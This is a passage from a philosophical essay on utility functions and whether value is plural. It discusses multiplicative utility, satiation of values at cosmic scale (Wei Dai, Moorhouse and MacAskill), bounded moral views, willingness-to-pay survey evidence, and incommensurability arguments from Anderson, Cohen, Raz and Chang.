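where the constant k makes the best outcome come out at 1. If the kᵢ add up to less than 1, k is positive and the goods reinforce each other. If they add up to more, k is negative, and if they add up to exactly 1, the additive form applies instead. Keeney's theorem requires utility independence for one attribute. It also requires preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between that attribute and any other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. His earlier paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) stresses that each assumption involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one, so a decision maker can check them. They do sometimes fail. Someone whose choice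 between jam and butter depends on whether there is bread violates preferential independence, and needs a more general function with more constants.

Keeney and Raiffa used the theory in 1971, when Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the president on how to develop the capital's airports until the end of the century. The options differed in which airports domestic, international and military aircraft would use. The work took place that summer and used 50 days of consultants' time (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993, *Airport Development for Mexico City*). The analysts assessed the utility function of the country's Director of Airports over six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, social disruption, noise and travel time to the airport. They then built a second model that included less tangible matters such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change plans later. Keeney reports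 that this work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendation, though he was not sure how much it affected the final decision.

The study shows that an official can compare safety with noise and cost on one scale without reducing the decision to whichever attribute is easiest to improve. Few people value a short drive to the airport for its own sake, but the mathematics is the same for ends as for means. The study is less useful as evidence of how anyone's values actually combine. Keeney recommends the additive and multiplicative forms for problems with about four attributes or more partly because they need few questions, and he accepts them as approximations when their conditions don't quite hold.

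### What the product form costs

A utility function that multiplies goods together preserves variety, because an outcome needs some of every good to have any value. For the same reason, one bad score can ruin an outcome that is excellent in every other way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a simple model in which the future's value is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the best one in a thousand score about 0.48 or more.

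Under these assumptions, only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the one-in-a-thousand future, which scores 0.48. If value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, about 69 per cent would be at least half as good as the corresponding one-in-a-thousand future. The share is larger because one low factor reduces an average much less than a product. For example, a future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.82 but a product of 0.1.

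Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest her wellbeing may be closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible for severe pain, which spoils much else in a person's life, but less plausible for every item on a list of goods. A life without mathematics is poorer, but most people would not call it worthless.

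The numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If the five factors always rose and fell together instead of being independent, the expected value would be 1/6 rather than 1/32. The exponents matter even more. Taking the fifth root of the product, much as we took the sixth root of the agent's utility earlier, leaves the ranking of futures unchanged. But it raises the expected value to about 0.4, and about 41 per cent of futures are then at least half as good as the one-in-a-thousand future, which scores about 0.86. The two functions differ only over gambles, such as how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for a chance of the best future. Multiplying does mean that a single flaw can greatly reduce a future's value, but the model's most striking figures also reflect how willing the agent is to gamble.

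The fragility is smaller if each good makes the others more valuable but none is indispensable. One way to do this is Keeney's form with k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, where losing one good entirely still leaves 0.3 of the value. Another is to add 1 to each quantity before multiplying, so that utility is (1 + x) × (1 + y). But an agent that can tolerate a missing good will sometimes spend on only one. If x costs $10 and y costs $1, the agent spends its first $9 on y, then divides the rest between the two. The more variety an agent insists on, the worse it tends to take the loss of one good, so it can't set the two entirely independently.

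### Does the theory forbid anything?

The defence so far allows almost any utility function, so one could object that expected utility theory forbids nothing. A person who does nothing about a looming danger could say that he assigns enormous utility to worlds where he survives without effort. If that is enough to make him rational, the theory seems only to describe whatever anyone does.

Part of the complaint is right. People who call playing the lottery foolish assume the player wants money, so their advice doesn't apply to someone who simply enjoys holding a ticket. The complaint is most serious for philosophers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls constructivists, who hold that a person's preferences define her utility function. On their view, no independent fact about her utilities could show that she chose wrongly. Other philosophers think there can be further evidence about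 her utilities, such as what she finds when she examines her own desires.

Even for constructivists, the theory limits which preferences can go together. Surveys have found that people offer about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 20,000. Suppose someone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds out of a billion. Losing 2,000 birds from a billion hardly changes how much another bird matters, so she should also be willing to pay about $80 for the next 2,000, and so on, up to about $800 for 20,000, as long as $800 is a small part of her wealth. She may care very little or a great deal about birds, and her utility may flatten out over billions of them. But she can't consistently value both 2,000 birds and 20,000 birds at $80 unless something important changes within that range.

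A fitted function also makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem (1965) assessed twenty US Air Force pilots' utility functions for landing safety, given the cloud ceiling height, the visibility and the fuel that would remain. Each pilot then chose one situation from each of forty pairs, and the researchers compared his choices with those his function implied. They judged the match satisfactory.

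These tests work only if the description of the outcomes stays fixed. If a pilot's choices had contradicted his function, he could have said that the two landings differed in some way the researchers had left out. The philosopher John Broome discussed this kind of reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the Alps, he picks the Alps, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, and so seem to violate transitivity. If he acted on them, he could pay a little to swap the Alps for Rome, a little more to swap Rome for home, and a little more to swap home for the Alps again.

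Maurice can answer that staying at home after turning down the Alps is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, since only the first is cowardly. With four outcomes instead of three, his preferences no longer form a circle. But redescribing outcomes in this way can explain away any apparent inconsistency, so if it is always allowed, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences.

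Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's distinction is legitimate if cowardice is a reasonable thing to care about, but it would not be legitimate to distinguish two otherwise identical weeks at home by which option came first in the brochure. This restriction gives the theory content, but applying it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't supply. That is awkward for anyone who likes expected utility theory for not judging people's ends.

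Those who want to keep the theory neutral about ends can let the agent's own concerns decide which outcomes are distinct. But if Maurice really cares about cowardice, he would rather stay at home without being offered a climbing trip in the Alps than stay at home after turning one down. He should therefore be willing to pay something to prevent the offer, whereas a man who is merely confused has no reason to. Redescribing the outcomes explains one choice but also predicts others, and an observer can check those predictions. The reply is convincing when the person invokes the same concern in many situations, and much less so when he invents a new one for every choice.

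Fine distinctions between outcomes also cause a technical problem, because the axioms apply to every lottery between the outcomes. One such lottery gives Maurice "home after turning down the Alps" if a coin lands heads and "home after turning down Rome" if it lands tails, even though he could choose only the coin toss and so never turned down either trip. It is unclear how he could face that choice, or what his preference about it would mean. The more an outcome's description includes about how it came about, the more of these lotteries there are, and the less we can learn about his utilities from his real choices.

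The case for valuing many goods can avoid most of this difficulty. The agent that multiplies pleasure, kittens and mathematics distinguishes outcomes only by how much of each good they contain, as even the pessimist's linear formula does. No special description of the thousandth kitten is needed to explain why the agent values it less than the first piece of mathematics.

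## The case that only values which grow with resources shape the outcome

A utility function can reward variety at one level of wealth and hardly at all at another. Wei Dai's position, between the pessimist's and the defender's, depends on this. He accepts that people have many values that don't reduce to one another, and he doesn't think maximising makes any of them disappear. But he argues that most of them are easy to satisfy with enough resources, so an agent with a whole galaxy might use nearly all of it on the few that aren't.

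His example is an alien who has all the values of a typical human being, plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce intense pleasure. He gives this goal orders of magnitude more utility than any of his others. While he can't make orgasmium, he spends his time on friends, work and music, and is hard to tell apart from anyone else. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI that can make it, the future becomes very simple, even though he has one more value than we do.

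The alien example shows that complex values can lead to a simple outcome, but only because Dai gave the alien a desire that doesn't satiate. The argument applies to human beings only if most of what we want satiates and something we want doesn't. Much of what people want for themselves does seem to satiate, since enough food, a comfortable home and thirty friends take limited resources. But someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can use any amount of resources. Dai was unsure which human values are like this. He remarked that if we knew our preferences perfectly, we could already picture the universe we would make.

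The two kinds of value are also not cleanly separate. A person's wish to have friends is soon satisfied, but her wish for people in general to have friends grows with the number of people. If she has the second wish, the value that scales is for whole lives, each of which may contain friendship, knowledge and music. A short list of scalable values can therefore lead to a future with many goods, and Dai himself noted that simple values do not always produce simple outcomes.

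### A fixed amount and a shrinking share

Suppose x is a good that the agent can always use more of, y is one that it soon has enough of, and both cost $1. The agent's utility function is

utility = x + 100 × ln(1 + y)

Each unit of x adds 1 to utility. The marginal utility of y is 100/(1 + y), which starts at 100 and falls to 1 when the agent has 99 units. The agent therefore spends its first $99 on y and every later dollar on x. With $1,000, it spends 9.9 per cent of its budget on y, and with $1 million about 0.01 per cent. If it had only $50, it would spend everything on y, and an observer would conclude that it valued nothing else. The alien likewise gives no sign of valuing orgasmium before he can make it.

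The agent has the same 99 units of y with $1 million as it had with $1,000, even though y takes a smaller share of its budget. Rich households likewise spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor ones do, yet they eat better. If y is friendship and x is orgasmium, a universe that consists almost entirely of orgasmium can still contain every friendship the agent wanted. Someone who finds that universe dismal may not value orgasmium, in which case her utility function differs from the agent's.

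A fall in the price of x, however, reduces the amount of y. If x costs ten cents, a dollar spent on it adds 10 to utility, so the agent stops buying y at 9 units. If x costs one cent, a dollar spent on it adds 100, and the agent buys no y at all, however large its budget. Growth in resources doesn't reduce the amount of the satiated good, but better technology for producing the scalable good can reduce it to zero. This matters for Dai's argument because a civilisation that can reach other galaxies has probably also become much better at making things. Whether the agent still buys y then depends on how much it values the first units. If we replace ln(1 + y) with ln(y), the marginal utility of y grows without limit as y approaches zero, and the agent still buys one unit when x costs a cent.

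Whether a good counts as satiated also depends on the other goods. A logarithm has no upper limit, so an agent with the utility function above always gains a little from more y. We can call y satiated only because the marginal utility of x never falls. Suppose instead that utility is √x + 100 × ln(1 + y), so that both goods have diminishing returns. The agent spends 98 per cent of a $1,000 budget on y, 18 per cent of a $1 million budget, and 0.02 per cent of a $1 trillion budget, although that still buys about 200 million units of y. A value can therefore take over without being linear, as long as its returns diminish more slowly than those of the others. But if its returns do diminish, the agent may have to become extremely rich before that value dominates.

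### When the satiated value multiplies the rest

Dai assumed that values add up. He warned that if a value that doesn't scale multiplies one that does, the first still matters at every scale. The following function is an example:

utility = x × y/(y + 100)

Here x might be the number of people in a civilisation, and y the amount it spends on keeping them free. The fraction y/(y + 100) acts as a quality score. It is 0 when y is 0, a half when y is 100, and close to 1 when y is 10,000. The score levels off as y grows, but because it multiplies x, a small improvement in it is worth more when x is larger.

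If both goods cost $1 and the budget is B, the agent does best when y = √(10,000 + 100B) − 100. With a budget of $1 million, y is about 9,900 units, or 1 per cent of the budget. The table compares the three functions.

| Budget | y bought if utility is x + 100 ln(1 + y) | y bought if utility is √x + 100 ln(1 + y) | y bought if utility is x × y/(y + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 99 (9.9%) | 976 (98%) | 232 (23%) |
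| $1 million | 99 (0.01%) | 181,000 (18%) | 9,900 (1%) |
| $1 trillion | 99 (almost 0%) | 200 million (0.02%) | 10 million (0.001%) |

In every column, the share of spending on y eventually shrinks towards zero, so the share is a poor measure of how much y matters. Taking utility with neither good as zero, an agent with $1 million that could buy no y would lose about 0.04 per cent of its utility under the first function and all of it under the product function.

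Dai suggested that if only a few human values scale, we might get almost all we want from a superintelligent AI that had just those values, and avoid the difficult and risky work of extracting the rest. This would be reasonable if our values combine as in the first function, but disastrous if they combine as in the last. Freedom and variety plausibly multiply with other values, since many people would value a vast population much less if nobody in it were free.

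### A ceiling on value as a whole

If every value satiates, no scalable value remains for the extra resources to go towards. Some moral views are bounded in this way. They hold that no outcome, however large, can have more than a fixed amount of value. This bound is a claim about what is valuable, not a cap that an agent adopts to limit one of its values.

A bound is attractive mainly because it avoids reckless gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live happy, free lives, without war and with little suffering. It occupies one solar system, while about 10²² stars may be within humanity's reach. Suppose value is linear in resources and the utopia uses its star as well as possible. A gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of using every reachable star equally well, and extinction otherwise, is then worth about 10¹⁷ times as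 much as a guaranteed utopia, but most people would choose the utopia.

A bound on total value doesn't by itself make an agent buy more than one good. The linear agent that spent $1,000 on kittens got 50,000 units of utility, where an equal split among three goods would have given it about 20,400. Suppose its old utility is U and its new utility is U/(U + 500), which can never exceed 1. A larger U still gives a larger result, so the agent still buys only kittens. But kittens alone now give 0.990 and the equal split gives 0.976, so splitting the money reduces its utility by only 1.4 per cent, compared with 59 per cent before. A bounded agent near its limit loses little by buying a variety of goods, so even a slight preference for variety would be enough to make it choose some.

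Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that bounded views generally make it this easy to do well. They ask which moral views would count a wide range of futures as "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve, with extinction counting as zero. They begin with views that limit the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and it may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity would then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a smooth value function is almost linear.

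Suppose, for example, that the value of the universe is T/(T + 1,000,000), where T is the amount of good in it, and that the rest of the universe contains 1,000,000 units while humanity can add at most 1. The second half of humanity's unit adds only one part in two million less value than the first half. The bounded view is therefore practically linear for humanity's choices, for the same reason that a small donor's gift hardly changes the value of the next dollar at the food charity.

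This argument doesn't work for every bounded function. A stretch of a curve looks straight only if it is short compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Suppose the value of T units of good in total is 1 − e^(−T/K), where K is a hundredth of what humanity could add. If N units exist elsewhere and humanity adds h, value rises by e^(−N/K) × (1 − e^(−h/K)). The good that exists elsewhere scales the value of all humanity's options by the same factor, so the first hundredth of humanity's resources yields 63 per cent of the value humanity could add, however many other civilisations there are. But an agent with this function would have strange priorities if it were unsure how full the universe is. The factor e^(−N/K) is tiny unless N is small, so the agent would choose almost as if the universe were nearly empty.

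### A limit on what humanity adds

The alternative is to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If the limit is far beyond anything humanity could reach, value is again almost linear over the range that matters, but with a low limit it is not. Suppose value is h/(h + 1), where h is the number of solar systems that humanity fills with flourishing lives. One system then achieves half the maximum value and 99 systems achieve 99 per cent, so filling all the remaining systems would add less than 1 per cent.

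Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, and that on the view in question, anything humanity adds beyond 10 units has no value. Under option A, humanity adds 10 units in either case, so the total is 10 or 20. Under option B, it adds 21 if the rest of the universe is empty and 1 if it isn't, so the total is 21 or 11. B dominates A, because even chances of 11 and 21 are better than even chances of 10 and 20. But on this view A is worth 10 and B is worth 5.5 on average, so A ranks higher.

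This is a serious problem for a theory of how good the universe is, but it matters less for what a utility maximiser can value. An agent may care about what its own civilisation does, in which case it is not indifferent between the two totals of 21 if its civilisation contributed to only one of them. Its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

### Goods and bads under a ceiling

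A view with a low limit also needs a rule for counting suffering and other bad things. *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes two methods. If g is the quantity of goods and b the quantity of bads, separate aggregation applies a bounded function to each quantity and adds the results, giving f(g) + k(b), where k is negative. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies a bounded function to the difference, giving f(g − b).

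Joint and separate aggregation can rank simple options differently. Let f(z) be z/(z + 1), and suppose each bad counts against an option as much as each good counts for it. One option yields 10 goods and 1 bad, and the other yields 5 goods and no bads. The second is worth 5/6, or 0.83, on either method. The first is worth f(9) = 0.90 if we aggregate jointly, but 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 if we aggregate separately.

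Separate aggregation is extremely demanding in a large civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that common-sense utopia, in one solar system, gets at least halfway to the upper limit. By symmetry, one solar system's worth of bads gets at least halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation of 10²² stars contains that amount if it devotes just one part in 10²² to bads, so it can't be more than half as good as the best future even if everything else is perfect. The same fraction of the world's wealth, given as $400 trillion in MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, is about four millionths of a cent.

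Separate aggregation can also make growth harmful. Suppose one part in a million of any civilisation is bad, whatever its size. With the function above, one solar system is worth about 0.5, a thousand are worth about 0.998, and a million are worth about 0.5 again, because the goods are already close to their limit at a thousand while the bads keep accumulating. One could avoid this by making the disvalue of bads rise much more slowly at first and flatten out much later. But then, in a small civilisation, a modest amount of pleasure would outweigh an enormous amount of suffering, which few people would accept. MacAskill estimates that bads deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods, which makes separate aggregation even more demanding.

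If goods have a ceiling and bads have none, Dai's argument applies in reverse. Preventing bads becomes the value that grows with resources, and a rich enough agent would devote almost all its further effort to it. Such an agent might even prefer extinction. In one illustration in *No Easy Eutopia*, the best future has a value of 1 and the worst −10,000, so a chance of the worst future of just over 1 in 10,000 would outweigh a near certainty of the best. A lower limit of −10 would raise that threshold to 1 in 11. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object to any lower limit that matters in practice, because in a world already close to it, an agent that aggregates goods and bads separately would accept any amount of further suffering in return for a small quantity of goods. This objection seems right, so such an agent faces an unattractive extreme with or without such a limit.

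Joint aggregation is more tolerant, since enough goods can always make up for some bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it probably does make mostly great futures easy to reach, but they object that it lets a tiny change make a huge difference to a future's value. Imagine a million galaxies of bads, exactly enough galaxies of goods to balance them, and one common-sense utopia around a single star. On the joint view, this future is mostly great, but without the utopia it is no better than extinction. The suffering would also be cancelled out on a linear view, so that part of the objection doesn't apply only to bounded views. Oddly, though, the future with the utopia is close to the best possible on the joint view, while its value is close to zero on a linear view.

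These problems are side effects of a low ceiling, and someone who adopts such a ceiling to protect many goods from a scalable one has to accept some of them. They don't show that a bounded agent is inconsistent.

### Evidence that people's values satiate

Contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, provide some evidence of where values flatten out. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues surveyed visitors to Atlanta shopping malls about preventing migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Three groups, each of just under 300 people, considered saving 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds respectively. The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

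Taken at face value, these answers imply that the value of saving birds stops growing before the first 2,000. But Carson (1997) points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so the first two groups may have thought they were paying for almost the same thing. Using averages that excluded the most extreme answers, he also found that offers rose by about $8 for each extra percentage point of the population, from a base of about $47. He still conceded that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, if a brief survey in a mall can be relied on.

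The labels suggest that some respondents may care about the proportion of the birds that survive instead of the number. Such a value is bounded, since the proportion can't exceed 100 per cent, but it increases all the way up to that point. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed instead that people who answer such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. On that account, the answers are flat because the satisfaction levels off, so they are weak evidence of how respondents value birds.

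David Schkade and John Payne repeated the questionnaire with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The participants' average offers for the three numbers of birds were $84, $62 and $122. Carson found that without the two largest answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. This is weak evidence, because he decided to drop those answers after seeing the data. Both sides also had a stake in the result. The oil company Exxon sponsored the set of experiments that included both bird studies, and Carson carries out surveys of this kind.

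Other surveys show more sensitivity. In another of the Exxon experiments, people offered about $29 to protect a wilderness area with a tenth of the total acreage, and about $79 to protect all 57 areas. Offers rose less than threefold for ten times the land, roughly with the square root of the area. Carson counted over 30 tests that compared independent groups of respondents, and argued that well-designed surveys can generally avoid insensitivity.

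Most such tests can't show how fast a value diminishes. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, pointed out that the standard test checks only whether the response to a larger quantity is statistically significant. They found only three studies from which one could judge whether the response was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that Desvousges and his coauthors had misinterpreted their study, which made the criticisms of it invalid. Willingness to pay also depends on the respondent's budget. Someone who offers $80 for 2,000 birds may care a hundred times as much about 200,000 and still be unable to spare $8,000.

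Studies of income give more precise numbers. In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used six large happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They estimated that marginal utility falls by about 1.26 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, with estimates from the separate surveys between 1.19 and 1.34. At that rate, an extra dollar is worth about 42 per cent as much to someone with twice the income.

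The utility of income has a ceiling if the figure is above 1, and no ceiling otherwise. If we extrapolate from 1.26, multiplying someone's income by ten closes 45 per cent of the gap between her present utility and the ceiling, and multiplying it by a million closes 97 per cent. At exactly 1, the utility function is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in income adds the same amount of utility. These two functions are hard to tell apart over the range of incomes people have, but very different at the scale Dai had in mind. The surveys also measure how people feel about their own lives, so they support the claim that personal wants satiate. Someone whose own wants have satiated may still value the millionth happy life as much as the first.

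Research on nature bears on how values combine. In *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital Values* (2023), Moritz Drupp and colleagues analysed more than 700 estimates of what people at different incomes would pay for the benefits of ecosystems. They found that willingness to pay rises by about 0.78 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0. In a utility function with constant elasticity of substitution, the elasticity between nature and manufactured goods is the inverse of this figure, or about 1.3, with a range from 1.0 to 1.7.

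This interval is narrow by the standards of environmental economics but too wide to settle the outcome. When one of two equally weighted goods costs a thousand times as much as the other, it gets half the budget at an elasticity of 1.0, but only 13 per cent at 1.28 and 1 per cent at 1.67. No one knows whether the elasticity stays constant when manufactured goods become a thousand times as abundant, since no population in the data has lived through such a change.

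The bird surveys cover a hundredfold range of quantities, and the income surveys compare people living on one planet at roughly the same time. Going from one star to 10²² stars spans 22 factors of ten, and a curve that fits the first two or three can take almost any shape over the rest.

Only thought experiments reach that scale. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, offers a choice between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The summary reports a strong intuition in favour of the utopia, which implies that the utopia, with one solar system's worth of flourishing, has more than a tenth of the value of the best achievable future. If that intuition can be trusted, it is a reason to think that human values satiate early. But people who can't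 picture the difference between one star and 10²² stars would have the same intuition whether or not their values satiated, and the mall visitors in Atlanta offered almost the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 20,000.

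## The case that some goods share no common scale

The pessimist, the defender of expected utility and Wei Dai all assume that every outcome can be ranked on a single numerical scale. Value pluralists hold that there are different kinds of goods that don't reduce to one another, and some conclude that no such scale exists. They make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some goods are irreplaceable, meaning that nothing we gain by giving one up restores what we lost. The second is that some pairs of goods are incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The third is that some goods have lexical priority over others, so that any amount of the higher good outranks every amount of the lower.

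Goods can be irreplaceable without being incomparable, though people often infer one from the other. The philosopher James Griffin warned against this inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates his point with ice cream. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla over one scoop of vanilla gives up nothing she would miss. If she chooses two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate, she may miss the chocolate, even though she clearly prefers the vanilla. She has compared the two options, but the one she prefers doesn't replace what she gave up.

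### Attachment to a particular thing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson defends the variety of our everyday judgements. When we call a subway station good or bad, we usually mean in some particular respect, such as being spacious and welcoming or menacing and dumpy. She argues that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. We love some things and respect or admire others. A person who valued her friends the way she values a comfortable chair would be making a mistake, even if she valued them far more than the chair.

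In later work, Anderson argued that if comparing the overall value of two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better. She thought it would be foolish and boring to rank every work of art. She also imagined someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, and said that in ordinary moral thinking we ask what this person owes to her mother and to her friend, without comparing their values. Ruth Chang replied that we do sometimes have to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless, as a gallery does when it has room for one more painting. The daughter also has to choose. If she decides that she owes her mother more, she has ranked the two outcomes, and a utility function only requires such a ranking.

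In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping particular valuable things, even when we could replace them with something of greater value. He thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as a mere vessel for beauty. According to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he gave three grounds for the bias: a thing's relationship to particular people, its value as the particular thing it is, and the idea that we should accept some things as given. A much better replacement can outweigh the bias.

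A utility function can represent this bias. Suppose an outcome's utility is the total beauty of its statues, minus 20 for every statue that someone has destroyed. The existing statue has a beauty of 100 and the replacement would have 110. Keeping the old one gives a utility of 100 and replacing it gives 110 − 20 = 90, so the agent keeps it. A replacement with a beauty of 130 would give 130 − 20 = 110, so the agent would accept it. The agent would then protect the new statue in the same way.

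A utility function describes what an agent prefers but not why, so someone who loves the statue and someone who wants a high score could have the same function. Cohen could object that this agent keeps the statue only to avoid losing 20 points, and so still treats it as a means to a high total. But that objection applies to a person who pursues utility as though it were the thing worth having, which expected utility theory doesn't require.

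A fixed penalty may also get some choices wrong. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) grants that a consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. But we may still seem to have stronger reason to preserve historic things than to promote them. Suppose a librarian could save two medieval manuscripts from a fire by burning a third, equally fine one to open an escape route. Under the penalty, she should burn it, since losing one is better than losing two, but some people would refuse. Their choices can still fit a utility function if the outcomes record whether the librarian burned a manuscript herself.

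It is less clear why losing a valuable thing should matter beyond the loss of its value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we have no reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation if a slightly more pleasant one could replace it. He also imagines discovering a forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. The forgery might be valuable in its own right, but we would have reason to exchange it for the original if we could. Samuel Scheffler proposes instead that we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we ourselves value. Valuing a thing involves attachment to it, and we can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also starts from attachment, and adds that severing it is painful. If he is right, part of the reason to keep the statue is to spare pain to the people who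 would miss it, and that pain is easy to put into a utility function.

Attachment by itself doesn't prevent collapse. Suppose the agent could sell its statue as rubble for $1,000 and spend the money on kittens, which give it 50 units of utility per dollar. It would gain 50,000 units and lose 120, so it would sell. To prevent the sale, the attachment would have to be worth about 500 times as much as the statue's beauty. Attachment also protects only what already exists, so it gives an agent that has only kittens no reason to acquire a painting.

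### Neither better, worse nor equal

Joseph Raz asks us to compare a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as a clarinettist. Many people find that neither seems better, and might conclude that the two are equally good. Chang gave the name "small-improvement argument" to a line of reasoning that excludes this answer. With $500 a year as the improvement, it goes like this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
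2. The legal career with an extra $500 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $500 is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra $500 would make law the better choice. It doesn't, so they are not equally good.

The argument is valid, but its first and third steps are open to doubt. A person who can't tell which career is better hasn't shown that neither is better. Perhaps law is slightly better and she lacks the knowledge or imagination to see it. In that case a single scale can still rank the careers, and she should treat her choice like any other choice under uncertainty.

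Others, including Griffin and John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. "Better career" may have borderline cases too, and in those cases it is neither true nor false that law is better. Broome also argued that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, and since vagueness is undeniable, we should reject incomparability. His argument relies on a controversial principle about comparisons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to it. A simpler reason to favour vagueness is that everyone already accepts that it exists.

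Chang thinks the two careers are comparable after all. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, we can go back up the series one sculptor at a time and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must be on a par.

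This reasoning looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Someone who distrusts the small steps there has the same reason to distrust them here. Parity does make it easier to explain how a person can choose well, since Chang holds that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options. Under Amartya Sen's less demanding standard, choosing an option is justified if it is not worse than any other, so a person may take either career even if the two are incomparable.

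### One agent with several utility functions

An agent violates completeness if it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Vasco Grilo defends completeness in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?* (2025) on the ground that we have to choose. He argues that if he gives money to one organisation instead of another, he at least implicitly ranks it as high or higher. Anthony DiGiovanni replied in the same discussion that having to choose doesn't settle whether it is rational to prefer one option, to be indifferent or to do neither. Indifference differs from having neither attitude because an indifferent agent will switch options for an extra dollar, while an agent with neither attitude may not.

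Such an agent can keep much of expected utility theory. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single utility function can assign A a higher expected utility than B whenever the agent prefers A to B. But the function also ranks pairs between which the agent has no preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can avoid this. If the agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If two functions in the set rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders, the agent has no preference between them.

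Suppose the committee has two members. One scores the legal career at 0.60 and the musical career at 0.40, and the other scores them at 0.40 and 0.60. A small rise in the legal salary raises their scores for the legal career to 0.61 and 0.41. Both members agree that this is an improvement, but they still disagree about whether law is better than music, as the small-improvement argument requires. If a huge rise in salary raised the scores for law to 0.81 and 0.61, both members would choose it.

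This agent's choices are more puzzling under risk. Suppose it must choose between two bets on the same coin toss. The first gives it law on heads and music on tails, each with a small bonus. The second gives it music on heads and law on tails, without the bonuses. Every member of the committee prefers the first bet, because both bets give each career the same probability and only the first adds a bonus. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent will have no preference between what the two bets give it. Caspar Hare, who devised the puzzle, thinks the agent should choose the first bet, but philosophers remain divided.

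To see whether such an agent keeps a variety of goods, suppose it has $100 to spend on pleasure and knowledge, which both cost $1 a unit. Its two utility functions are

3 × pleasure + knowledge

pleasure + 3 × knowledge

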